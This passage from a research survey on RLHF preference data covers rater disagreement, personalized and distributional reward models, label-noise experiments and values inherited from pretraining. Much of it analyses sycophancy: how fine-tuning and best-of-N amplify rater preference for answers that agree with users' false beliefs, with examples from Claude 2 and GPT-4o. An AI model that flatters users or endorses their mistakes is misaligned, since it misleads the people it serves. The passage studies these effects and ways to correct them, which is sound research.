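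Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why raters disagree. They used two datasets with several raters per pair, and found real disagreement in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They examined 50 of these pairs from each dataset and assigned one or more causes to each disagreement. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth of the cases in each dataset, and errors to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

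Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite this work as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of disagreements. The evidence for that limit is thin. The error category covers faults in the answers, such as invented facts, which some raters may miss. The text doesn't show whether a rater chose carelessly, and almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a plausible reason for a random choice. Asking the same raters again would be a better test, because people with firm preferences should repeat their choices more often than people who chose carelessly.

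Many of the genuine disagreements are also fairly minor. A chatbot can resolve an unclear prompt by asking what the user meant, and it can let users choose how long its answers should be. Neither requires a theory of how to combine moral values.

### Predicting a spread as well as a mean

A developer who wants to treat divided pairs differently first has to find them. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favored one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, so a small gap between the two scores was a poor sign of disagreement. The models did slightly worse than guessing at identifying divided pairs. Even if the gap accurately reflected how raters split, a small one could mean either that they were indifferent or that they held firm, opposing preferences.

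Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the predicted chance of preferring A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores. On the combined HH-RLHF data, judging answers by the bottom 1% of this second kind of distribution cut the preference for jailbroken answers to 13.4%, from 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This rule avoids answers that some raters strongly dislike, which suits safety but would also steer a chatbot away from legitimate minority views.

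Zhang and colleagues changed the training to use every rater's label, including ties and preference strength. Their mean-and-spread model predicted raters' choices on MultiPref about as well as an ordinary model did, with 66.4% accuracy against 66.3%. Given one pair of responses that raters disagreed on and one that they agreed on, it could tell which was which about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is an improvement, but it is too unreliable for deciding how to handle individual prompts.

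Comparisons alone also cannot determine how widely an answer's scores are spread. Suppose two answers have mean scores of 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. Doubling all four numbers leaves the predicted preference at 76%, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two versions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding two labels to each answer, recording whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 2, and an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 16% chance of clearing the second, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation about 1.

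Existing datasets rarely contain anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them with another reward model or an AI judge. With labels from one AI judge, a model trained on MultiPref scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, it scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%. Training on a larger dataset, HelpSteer3, brought gains on both benchmarks, though only half a point on PPE-P. The models with anchor labels were also more robust during PPO and chose better answers in best-of-N sampling.

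These results support using the method to train stronger reward models, but they provide little evidence about whether it serves users who disagree. Some of the improvement may come from other models' judgments, passed on through the extra labels. The fine-tuning tests also used a gold reward model that gives each answer a single score, so they cannot show whether people with different preferences were each better off.

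### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

Several reward models can preserve the split. In the 60–40 case, one model would favor A and another B, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The developer fine-tunes a policy on each model, then uses the weights as probabilities to pick a policy at random for each request. The mixture then gives A about 60% of the time, however strongly each policy favors its own answer.

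*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this idea without needing to know who the raters are. For each pair of answers, the weighted share of reward models that score one answer higher should match the share of people who prefer it. The number of models needed for a mean squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Finding models that match perfectly is computationally intractable in general, so the paper uses an approximate training method. The models need not correspond to real groups of people, because the shares are measured separately for each pair. If 60% of raters favor A on one prompt and 60% favor D on another, we can't tell from the shares whether the same people made both choices.

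If the dataset identifies its raters, a developer can fit a separate reward function to each person. Park and colleagues learn one set of features for everyone, such as accuracy and brevity, and estimate each person's weights on them. Grouping similar people is a compromise between pooling everyone, which biases the estimates when tastes differ, and treating each person separately, which leaves less data for each estimate.

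There can be very little data per person. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) removed the least active participants from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and the remaining 1,287 had an average of six conversations each. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), dividing 21 raters into two groups produced reward models with accuracies of 53.2% and 52.7%, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model, all barely better than guessing. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to judge personalized answers, and their scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. Even trained human raters agreed only moderately on that task.

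The best test of personalization so far involved the people who had supplied the preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk with four Llama models without knowing which was which. One was an off-the-shelf model, one had personal information in its prompt, and one was trained with DPO on everyone's pooled preferences. The fourth was trained with a personalized form of DPO that learned a short numerical code for each participant.

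| Model | Chosen as best first response | Rating relative to off-the-shelf model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Off-the-shelf | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Fine-tuning on PRISM produced most of the benefit, even without personalization. Personalization added about 1.5 points to the ratings, and the two fine-tuned models did not differ significantly in how often participants ranked them first after a full conversation.

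This is evidence that pooling people from many countries need not produce a model that suits nobody. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences, and that their choice of topic and style may already give a pooled model a good deal of information about them. But an average over ordinary conversations could hide large losses on the few prompts where people strongly disagree. The participants were also disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking, and the experiment tested personalized policies without training separate reward models.

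Personalization also gives people more of what they reward in the short term. The two fine-tuned models wrote longer answers, flattered users more and acted more like a friend. Participants tended to rate such answers higher, although personalized fine-tuning kept some of its advantage after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length. Halpern and colleagues worry about echo chambers, which is one reason they prefer a small set of reward models to one for every user.

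Researchers often test personalization on simulated users because real ones are expensive. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same overall order as the humans did, but they picked the same favorite as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. Simulated users also favored the first model they were shown in 45% of trials and the last model in only 7%. They may be good enough for comparing training methods on average, but they are a poor test of whether a personalized model suits a particular person.

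## What theory says about how rater bias grows in fine-tuning

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and wrongly suggests that it probably can. The base policy agrees with the user in 30% of its answers and corrects the mistake in the rest, while raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time. The fine-tuned policy then agrees about 39% of the time at β = 1, 76% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10.

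The calculation assumes that all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another. The score gap is about 0.41, as in the earlier 60–40 case, but here the majority's choice is wrong. Fine-tuning again multiplies the base policy's odds, now 30 to 70, by 1.5^β.

Agreeing with a user's false belief is a form of sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when fine-tuning increases it, without assuming equal scores. Their theory covers consistent bias, which most theorems about coverage and dataset size leave out.

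### When fine-tuning makes a behavior more common

They begin with a fixed reward model. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Because the exact solution reweights the base policy's answers by exp(β × r), where r is the reward,

change in the average of A = Cov(A, exp(β × r)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the base policy's answers to the prompt, and Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the same answers. Agreement grows exactly when this covariance is positive. The same formula holds for refusals, length or any other bounded measure of an answer.

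For a yes-or-no behavior, it becomes

change = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the base policy's agreement rate, m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over its agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the muscle example at β = 1, m₁ is 1.5, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.15, so the agreement rate rises by 0.21 × 0.5 / 1.15, or about 9 percentage points.

The factor p × (1 − p) is tiny when the base policy almost always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident policy is largely unaffected, but this is true only under mild pressure. With the same reward gap, a base policy that agreed with the user once in a thousand answers would agree about 5% of the time after fine-tuning at β = 10, and about 77% of the time at β = 20, the pressure Malik and colleagues used for PPO.

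When β is small, the change is approximately β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers), so a developer could predict its direction from the two means alone. When β is larger, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. The agreeing answers have a mean of only 0.03, and at β = 1 agreement falls from 30% to 16%. At β = 5 it rises to 99%, because the policy puts most of its probability on the rare agreeing answers that score 3.

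Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If there are no ties, then

change in the average of A = N × Cov(A, U^(N − 1))

This formula is exact, and because U depends only on the ranking, the size of the reward gap no longer matters. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, best-of-N returns a correction only when all N draws are corrections. If 30% of answers agree before selection, 76% agree at N = 4 and 99.7% at N = 16, whether raters preferred agreement 51% of the time or 99%. In practice, the scores of the two kinds of answer overlap, so the result depends on which kind is more common among the highest-scoring answers.

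### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The next step is to find what in the preference data makes a reward model favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. If P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, the mixed-pair bias is

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

over mixed pairs drawn from the base policy's answers. When every mixed pair splits 60–40, B is 0.41.

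If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the reward model has learned them perfectly, B equals the difference between the mean scores of agreeing and correcting answers. This is because the log-odds for each pair are the difference between its two scores, and the mean of those differences is the difference between the mean scores.

Agreeing answers can win most mixed pairs and still leave B negative, because log-odds heavily weight lopsided losses. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth, which adds dangerous advice, wins 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs overall. But the log-odds are about 0.41 for a 60% chance and −4.6 for a 1% chance, so B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09.

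That negative value would be falsely reassuring. If the base policy agrees 30% of the time, fine-tuning reduces agreement only when β is below about 0.1. Agreement rises to 37% at β = 1 and 75% at β = 5. Fine-tuning nearly eliminates the dangerous answers, but the ordinary agreeing answers still outscore the corrections. B is therefore reliable only for weak optimization. Developers typically optimize more strongly, so they need to know how the scores are distributed within each group.

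B can also mislead when raters' choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, which is common when a dataset pools people who want different things. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward model scores agreeing answers 0.07 lower on average. They also prove that a large enough bias always produces a positive gap:

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

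where ε is the model's average error in predicting the mixed-pair probabilities, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90%, a B of 0.41 guarantees a gap in favor of agreement only when the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points.

A balanced set of topics does not prevent this kind of bias. Suppose half the users in a dataset overstate a medicine's benefits and half understate them, and raters prefer agreement in both cases. The comparisons don't favor either view of the medicine overall, but they consistently reward telling users they are right.

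Checking whether raters agree may not reveal the problem either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can give raters the same bias, which makes their labels look reliable.

### Evidence that raters favor agreement

The best-known evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted raters' choices in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

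With the other features held constant, any one feature changed a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. A six-point effect, or a 56–44 preference for agreement, would raise the base policy in the muscle example from 30% agreement to about 59% at β = 5.

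Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each sycophantic answer was the one that a related reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

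Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. These raters did not write the prompts and could not look anything up. Their mistakes probably came more from persuasive writing than from a wish to be flattered, so telling raters not to reward flattery might not help much.

Some sycophancy comes from sources other than raters' choices. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which Sharma and colleagues attribute partly to earlier training. Reinforcement learning then made it more likely to praise writing that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling with an earlier Claude model, that Claude model became less likely to repeat such mistakes or to adopt a user's wrong answer to a factual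 question.

They also had Claude 2's reward model pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model prompted to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred a truthful answer still picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. The reward model therefore accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points, and the lack of truthful answers accounts for the rest.

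Agreeing with a user is often correct, which weakens much of this evidence. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether the user's claims were valid and how strongly each answer endorsed them. They applied this to HH-RLHF, votes by visitors to the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries.

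| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the 60% in the muscle example, and about 52% in Community Alignment. But these figures include many prompts where the user was right, and the preference for agreement was often strongest on those prompts. The last column, which gives the share of preferred answers that were more agreeable minus the share that were less agreeable, is closer to the quantity the theory depends on. It varies so much between datasets that it looks too simple to say that people generally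 prefer to hear they are right.

A reward model could learn to favor agreement with users even if its raters are unbiased. If most users in a dataset are right, then answers that agree with them are usually accurate, and one cannot tell from the comparisons whether raters preferred the agreement or the accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that such data may teach a reward model to associate agreement in general with reward. This cannot happen in the theory of mixed-pair bias, which assumes unlimited comparisons for every prompt, but real reward models must generalize across prompts.

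A reward model may therefore prefer agreement even if its raters were unbiased. The remedy depends on whether they were. Adding prompts in which the user is wrong would help the model separate agreement from accuracy if raters are unbiased, but would make the problem worse if raters reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

### Testing the predicted direction

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap in three public reward models of about 0.4 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They took their prompts from the earlier work by Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts the user suggested an answer to a factual question, and in others the user challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate and correct mistakes.

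The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so these reward models have no general bias toward agreement.

The estimate is rough. Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment, and an answer written under instructions to support the user may also sound warmer or more confident. At least one of their prompts contained no false belief to correct, because the user was guessing the model's favorite color.

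They then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N on answers from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell where it favored correction, as the theory predicts. A PPO-trained version of that language model was also more sycophantic than its starting version.

The best-of-N result follows partly from arithmetic, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winning answers. The test does show that a gap measured on deliberately one-sided answers carries over to another model's ordinary answers. It does not show whether rater bias leads to the gap in rewards. To test that, researchers would have to measure the mixed-pair bias in a dataset, train a reward model on it, and check whether the predicted gap appears.

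The theory also assumes that fine-tuning finds the best possible policy for each prompt separately. Real policies use the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to agree in one conversation can change answers in another. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

Overoptimization could also add to the sycophancy that raters cause, or partly hide it. When a deployed model becomes more sycophantic, as GPT-4o did after an update in 2025, we cannot tell from the theory alone how much of the change came from biased feedback.

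### Penalizing agreement

If developers cannot remove the bias from the data, they can try to cancel it during fine-tuning. Shapira and colleagues look for a policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the base policy does, and otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the ordinary fine-tuned policy. They prove that there is exactly one. A developer gets it by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief, where

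λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

In the muscle example, λ is 0.41 at every β, and agreement returns to 30%. The penalty does not change the relative probabilities of any two correcting answers, or of any two agreeing answers, so the policy still learns which corrections raters find clearest. But the method only prevents agreement from increasing, so the base policy's 30% remains.

A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. It keeps average sycophancy from rising, but sycophancy can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

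They did not train a model with either penalty. The closest test is in an earlier paper, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024). Papadatos and Freedman trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to score how sycophantic an answer was, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, varying whether the user claimed to like or dislike each poem. As N rose to 32 in best-of-N sampling, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion with the ordinary reward model and less with the penalized one.

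This shows that a penalty can work under moderate pressure. Papadatos and Freedman left the effect on answer quality for later work and caution that probes can be brittle.

The penalty depends on correctly judging whether the user is wrong and whether the answer endorses the mistake. An answer can support a false belief without stating it, for example by calling a settled question "complex and still debated". If the detector misses one in twenty agreeing answers in the muscle example, a policy trained with a penalty of 0.41 still agrees 62% of the time at β = 10, mostly through answers the detector misses. Even an unlimited penalty would reduce agreement only to about 55%.

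The opposite error is also harmful, because a detector that wrongly flags answers as too agreeable will train the policy to contradict users who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their automated grader with the majority judgment of three co-authors on 299 answers. The grader caught all 131 answers that the majority considered inappropriately agreeable, but it also flagged 24 others, about 15% of its flags. No policy had been optimized against the grader, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform as a training penalty.

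### Changing who does the rating

Shapira and colleagues see their results as a reason to rely less on human raters and more on explicit rules or AI feedback. But AI raters can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge reward agreement. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with judges whose instructions either emphasized or played down each value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasized the values than when they played them down. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

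Another option is to keep human raters but change which prompts they judge. Raters may favor an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this practice produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than having strangers rate the answers, but they have not tested it.

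Suppose people who hold a false belief choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 40% of the time. If the believers rate answers to their own prompts, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. If independent raters judge the answers instead and a quarter of them share the belief, the agreeing answer wins 50%, and the bias disappears. If half of them share it, the agreeing answer wins 60%, as in the muscle example. Independent raters would therefore help less with more common mistakes. A more varied pool would help with a common mistake only if it included enough people who recognized the mistake.

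The existing datasets give mixed support to the conjecture. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts, and they showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. Across all claims, though, the preference was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues say raters chose answers as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in their prompts, candidate answers and instructions. A cleaner test would be to have both the people who wrote the prompts and strangers judge the same pairs of answers, then train a separate reward model on each group's choices.

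## Experiments that change a reward model's training data

To find out how much a fault in the preference data matters, researchers train otherwise identical reward models on datasets that differ in one property. Some experiments corrupt the labels, while others change the number of comparisons, their source or the candidate answers. A few keep the data fixed and change the language model that becomes the reward model, which shows how much the results depend on that model rather than on the data.

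### Random label errors

The simplest of these experiments flips labels, so that the losing answer counts as the winner. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They kept the prompts and answers fixed and trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on held-out pairs and on RewardBench stayed roughly steady until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels.

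"Steady" is a slight overstatement. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best held-out accuracy, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF kept only 78.9%. If that model's best accuracy was 70%, random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, would have kept 71% of it.

The models' confidence fell much sooner. As the share of flipped labels rose, the predicted probability that the better answer would win moved toward 50%. This was partly an improvement, because the models had been overconfident. With 30% of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual results fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

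As with the mistaken button presses described earlier, random errors shrink a score gap but do not reverse it unless they affect more than half the labels. If raters prefer an answer with probability q, flipping a share p of the labels changes that probability to

0.5 + (1 − 2p) × (q − 0.5)

With 30% of labels flipped, a 70–30 preference becomes 58–42, and the fitted score gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.32. Distinguishing 58% from an even split takes at least six times as many comparisons as distinguishing 70%, and a flip rate of 40% raises this to at least 25 times as many. A large dataset can therefore contain many random errors before accuracy falls.

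Random errors do more damage to the size of the gaps, and they compress strong preferences the most. If 99% of raters reject a dangerous answer, the fitted gap is about 4.6, more than five times the gap for the 70–30 pair. With 30% of labels flipped, it falls to 0.83, less than three times the gap for the 70–30 pair, which also shrinks. This would not affect best-of-N sampling, but PPO would penalize the dangerous answer too weakly.

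*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports the same split between accuracy and confidence on HH-RLHF. A reward model built from DeBERTa, a small language model, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of labels swapped, but swapping about 16% halved its average score gap. For a model built from Gemma-2-2B, halving the gap took about 33%. Swapping half the labels leaves no information in them, yet the correlation between scores and answer length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39. The labels cannot have taught the model that pattern, so it must have come from the starting model or from chance in training.

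In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used HelpSteer2, whose raters mark preferences on a seven-level scale from "significantly worse" to "significantly better", and replaced some labels with a level drawn at random. They kept the language model (Llama-3.1-8B), the answers and the other training settings the same. A random level points in the right direction as often as in the wrong one, so replacing a given share of labels weakens the signal about as much as flipping half that share.

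| Labels replaced at random | Roughly equivalent share flipped | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The RM-Bench benchmark varies the style of answers separately from their content. On RewardBench, the decline begins earlier than the results from Shen and colleagues suggest, but small differences between rows may be chance. In a companion test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down. The RewardBench score was 0.808 with 75% of labels moved and 0.846 with all of them moved, slightly above the score with clean data.

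In the second kind of corruption, which they call "systematic shift", each label had an equal chance of moving up or down one level. Such a move can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into a preference for the other answer, so this corruption is not a systematic bias in the sense that matters here.

Real errors are also less evenly spread than artificial ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that error rates in public preference datasets range from very low to nearly 50%, and reports that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. A dataset with an average error rate of 20% could have almost no errors on simple questions and an error rate close to 50% on hard ones. In that case, no number of extra comparisons would help much on the hard questions.

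### Errors that favor one feature

How well a reward model tolerates random label errors is a poor guide to how well it tolerates biased ones, even when the number of wrong labels is the same. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of a dataset's pairs, the shorter answer is better in the other half, and raters choose the better answer 80% of the time. If 30% of all labels flip at random, the better answer still wins 62% of the time in both halves, so a reward model with enough data can rank every pair correctly.

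If the same number of labels are flipped, but only in comparisons that the shorter answer won, the shorter answer wins only 32% of the comparisons where it is better. A reward model that fits these labels will score the longer answer higher in every pair and be wrong about half of them. Flipping 19% of the labels this way would be enough to cause this.

A developer who chose between the two datasets by held-out accuracy would choose the biased one, even though it produces the worse model. If each dataset's held-out labels have the same kind of errors as its training labels, the model that always prefers the longer answer predicts 80% of its held-out labels, while the correct model, trained on labels with random errors, predicts only 62%.

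A much smaller bias can also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers a shift from 50% to 53% in how often raters choose one of two equally good answers. This creates a score gap of 0.12. At β = 20, if the base policy produces both answers equally often, the exact solution would produce the favored answer 92% of the time. Flipping 30% of labels at random would create no gap between two equally good answers, apart from sampling error.

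### Values inherited from the starting model

A reward model starts as a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that model remains after training on preferences.

The method, exhaustive token search, has a reward model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This produces a complete ranking of one-token answers, so researchers don't have to choose which answers to sample. In earlier work with this method, a reward model built from Google's Gemma ranked variants of "Love" highest, while one built from Meta's Llama ranked variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

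To compare more than a few striking words, Christian and colleagues used lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The lists covered agency words, such as "success" and "ability", which concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", which concern relationships. For each reward model, the researchers took the median rank of the words on each list.

They applied this to ten leading public reward models and 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations, and relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among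 their ten highest-scoring tokens (3.7 against 2.3 on average). The Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

The same difference appears in the language models before reward-model training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma and Llama gave each one-word answer. They also considered the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. As in DPO, this reward is proportional to the log of a ratio, which here is Llama's probability for an answer divided by Gemma's.

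They multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities because very rare tokens can have huge ratios. On the resulting scale, "Freedom" was the answer that most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma model. "Love" was at the other end, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the difference generally grew with model size.

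Public reward models differ in many ways, so a controlled experiment is more informative than a comparison of them. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data, settings and loss function. With about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models' rankings of agency and communion words was widest at the start of training. It narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing and never closed.

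A repeat of the experiment used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a collection that does not overlap with Skywork. The number of pairs mattered, but their source made little difference. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma.

Even that was not enough for every starting model. A reward model built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favored communion more than the Gemma one did. Its gap with the others did not narrow on the Skywork data and may have widened. A gap also remained after training on more than 100,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues found another large gap between public Llama and Gemma reward models that had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those models were trained with a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

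This is the best evidence that preference data are not the only source of a reward model's values. It also fits the theory of coverage. Ordinary preference datasets probably contain few pairs that compare freedom with love, so how the reward model scores them depends mostly on the model it was trained from. More pairs help if some of them make that comparison. A broader group of raters would not help much unless the prompts and answers let them express a preference between the two.

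The size of the effect in ordinary use is less certain. One-word answers are unlike typical chat responses, although earlier work found similar patterns in longer ones. The controlled runs trained only a small set of added weights, and training all the weights might remove more of the inherited difference. Christian and colleagues did not use these reward models to fine-tune a policy.

A policy could acquire the same tendency twice, once from its base model and once from its reward model. Suppose a base policy answers "Love" three times as often as "Freedom", and a reward model from the same family scores "Love" 0.3 higher. At β = 5, the tuned policy would answer "Love" about 13 times as often. If the reward model scored the two equally, the ratio would stay at three to one.

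*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support from fine-tuned policies. It uses a psychological model of polite speech to measure how language models trade off competing goals during reinforcement learning. The models' values shifted most early in training, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback dataset or training method.

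### More pairs and better pairs

Adding comparisons often helps less than choosing a suitable dataset. Shen and colleagues found that 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results on RewardBench than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Each doubling of PKU-SafeRLHF raised held-out accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, the largest gain among the four datasets, but adding data sometimes lowered RewardBench scores. The log M law predicts slow growth even for clean labels. A decline suggests that the reward model learned something from the added pairs that does not improve its benchmark score.

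In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public test of data size against data quality. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, called SynPref-40M, from more than 40 kinds of public sources, and trained their main reward models on a curated subset of 26 million.

The curation had two stages. In the first, human raters checked a small set of pairs under a detailed protocol. They had to check facts with a search engine and could consult AI models, but made the final decision themselves. AI models then labeled a larger set, using similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples. The developers trained a reward model on the AI-labeled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones, and searched the unchecked pool for pairs similar to those it got wrong. They repeated this for eight rounds and accumulated about a million pairs, fewer than half of them fully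 verified by humans.

The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without new human labels. It used the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked pairs. A pair stayed in the dataset if its original label agreed with the model trained on human-checked pairs and with either the other reward model or the AI judges. The developers also tried reversing the labels of rejected pairs and putting them back.

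Experiments on an earlier version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, separated the effect of curation from that of size. The table shows average benchmark scores for reward models trained on first-stage data.

| Treatment of the data | Starting set | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI models only | 71.0 | 74.2 |
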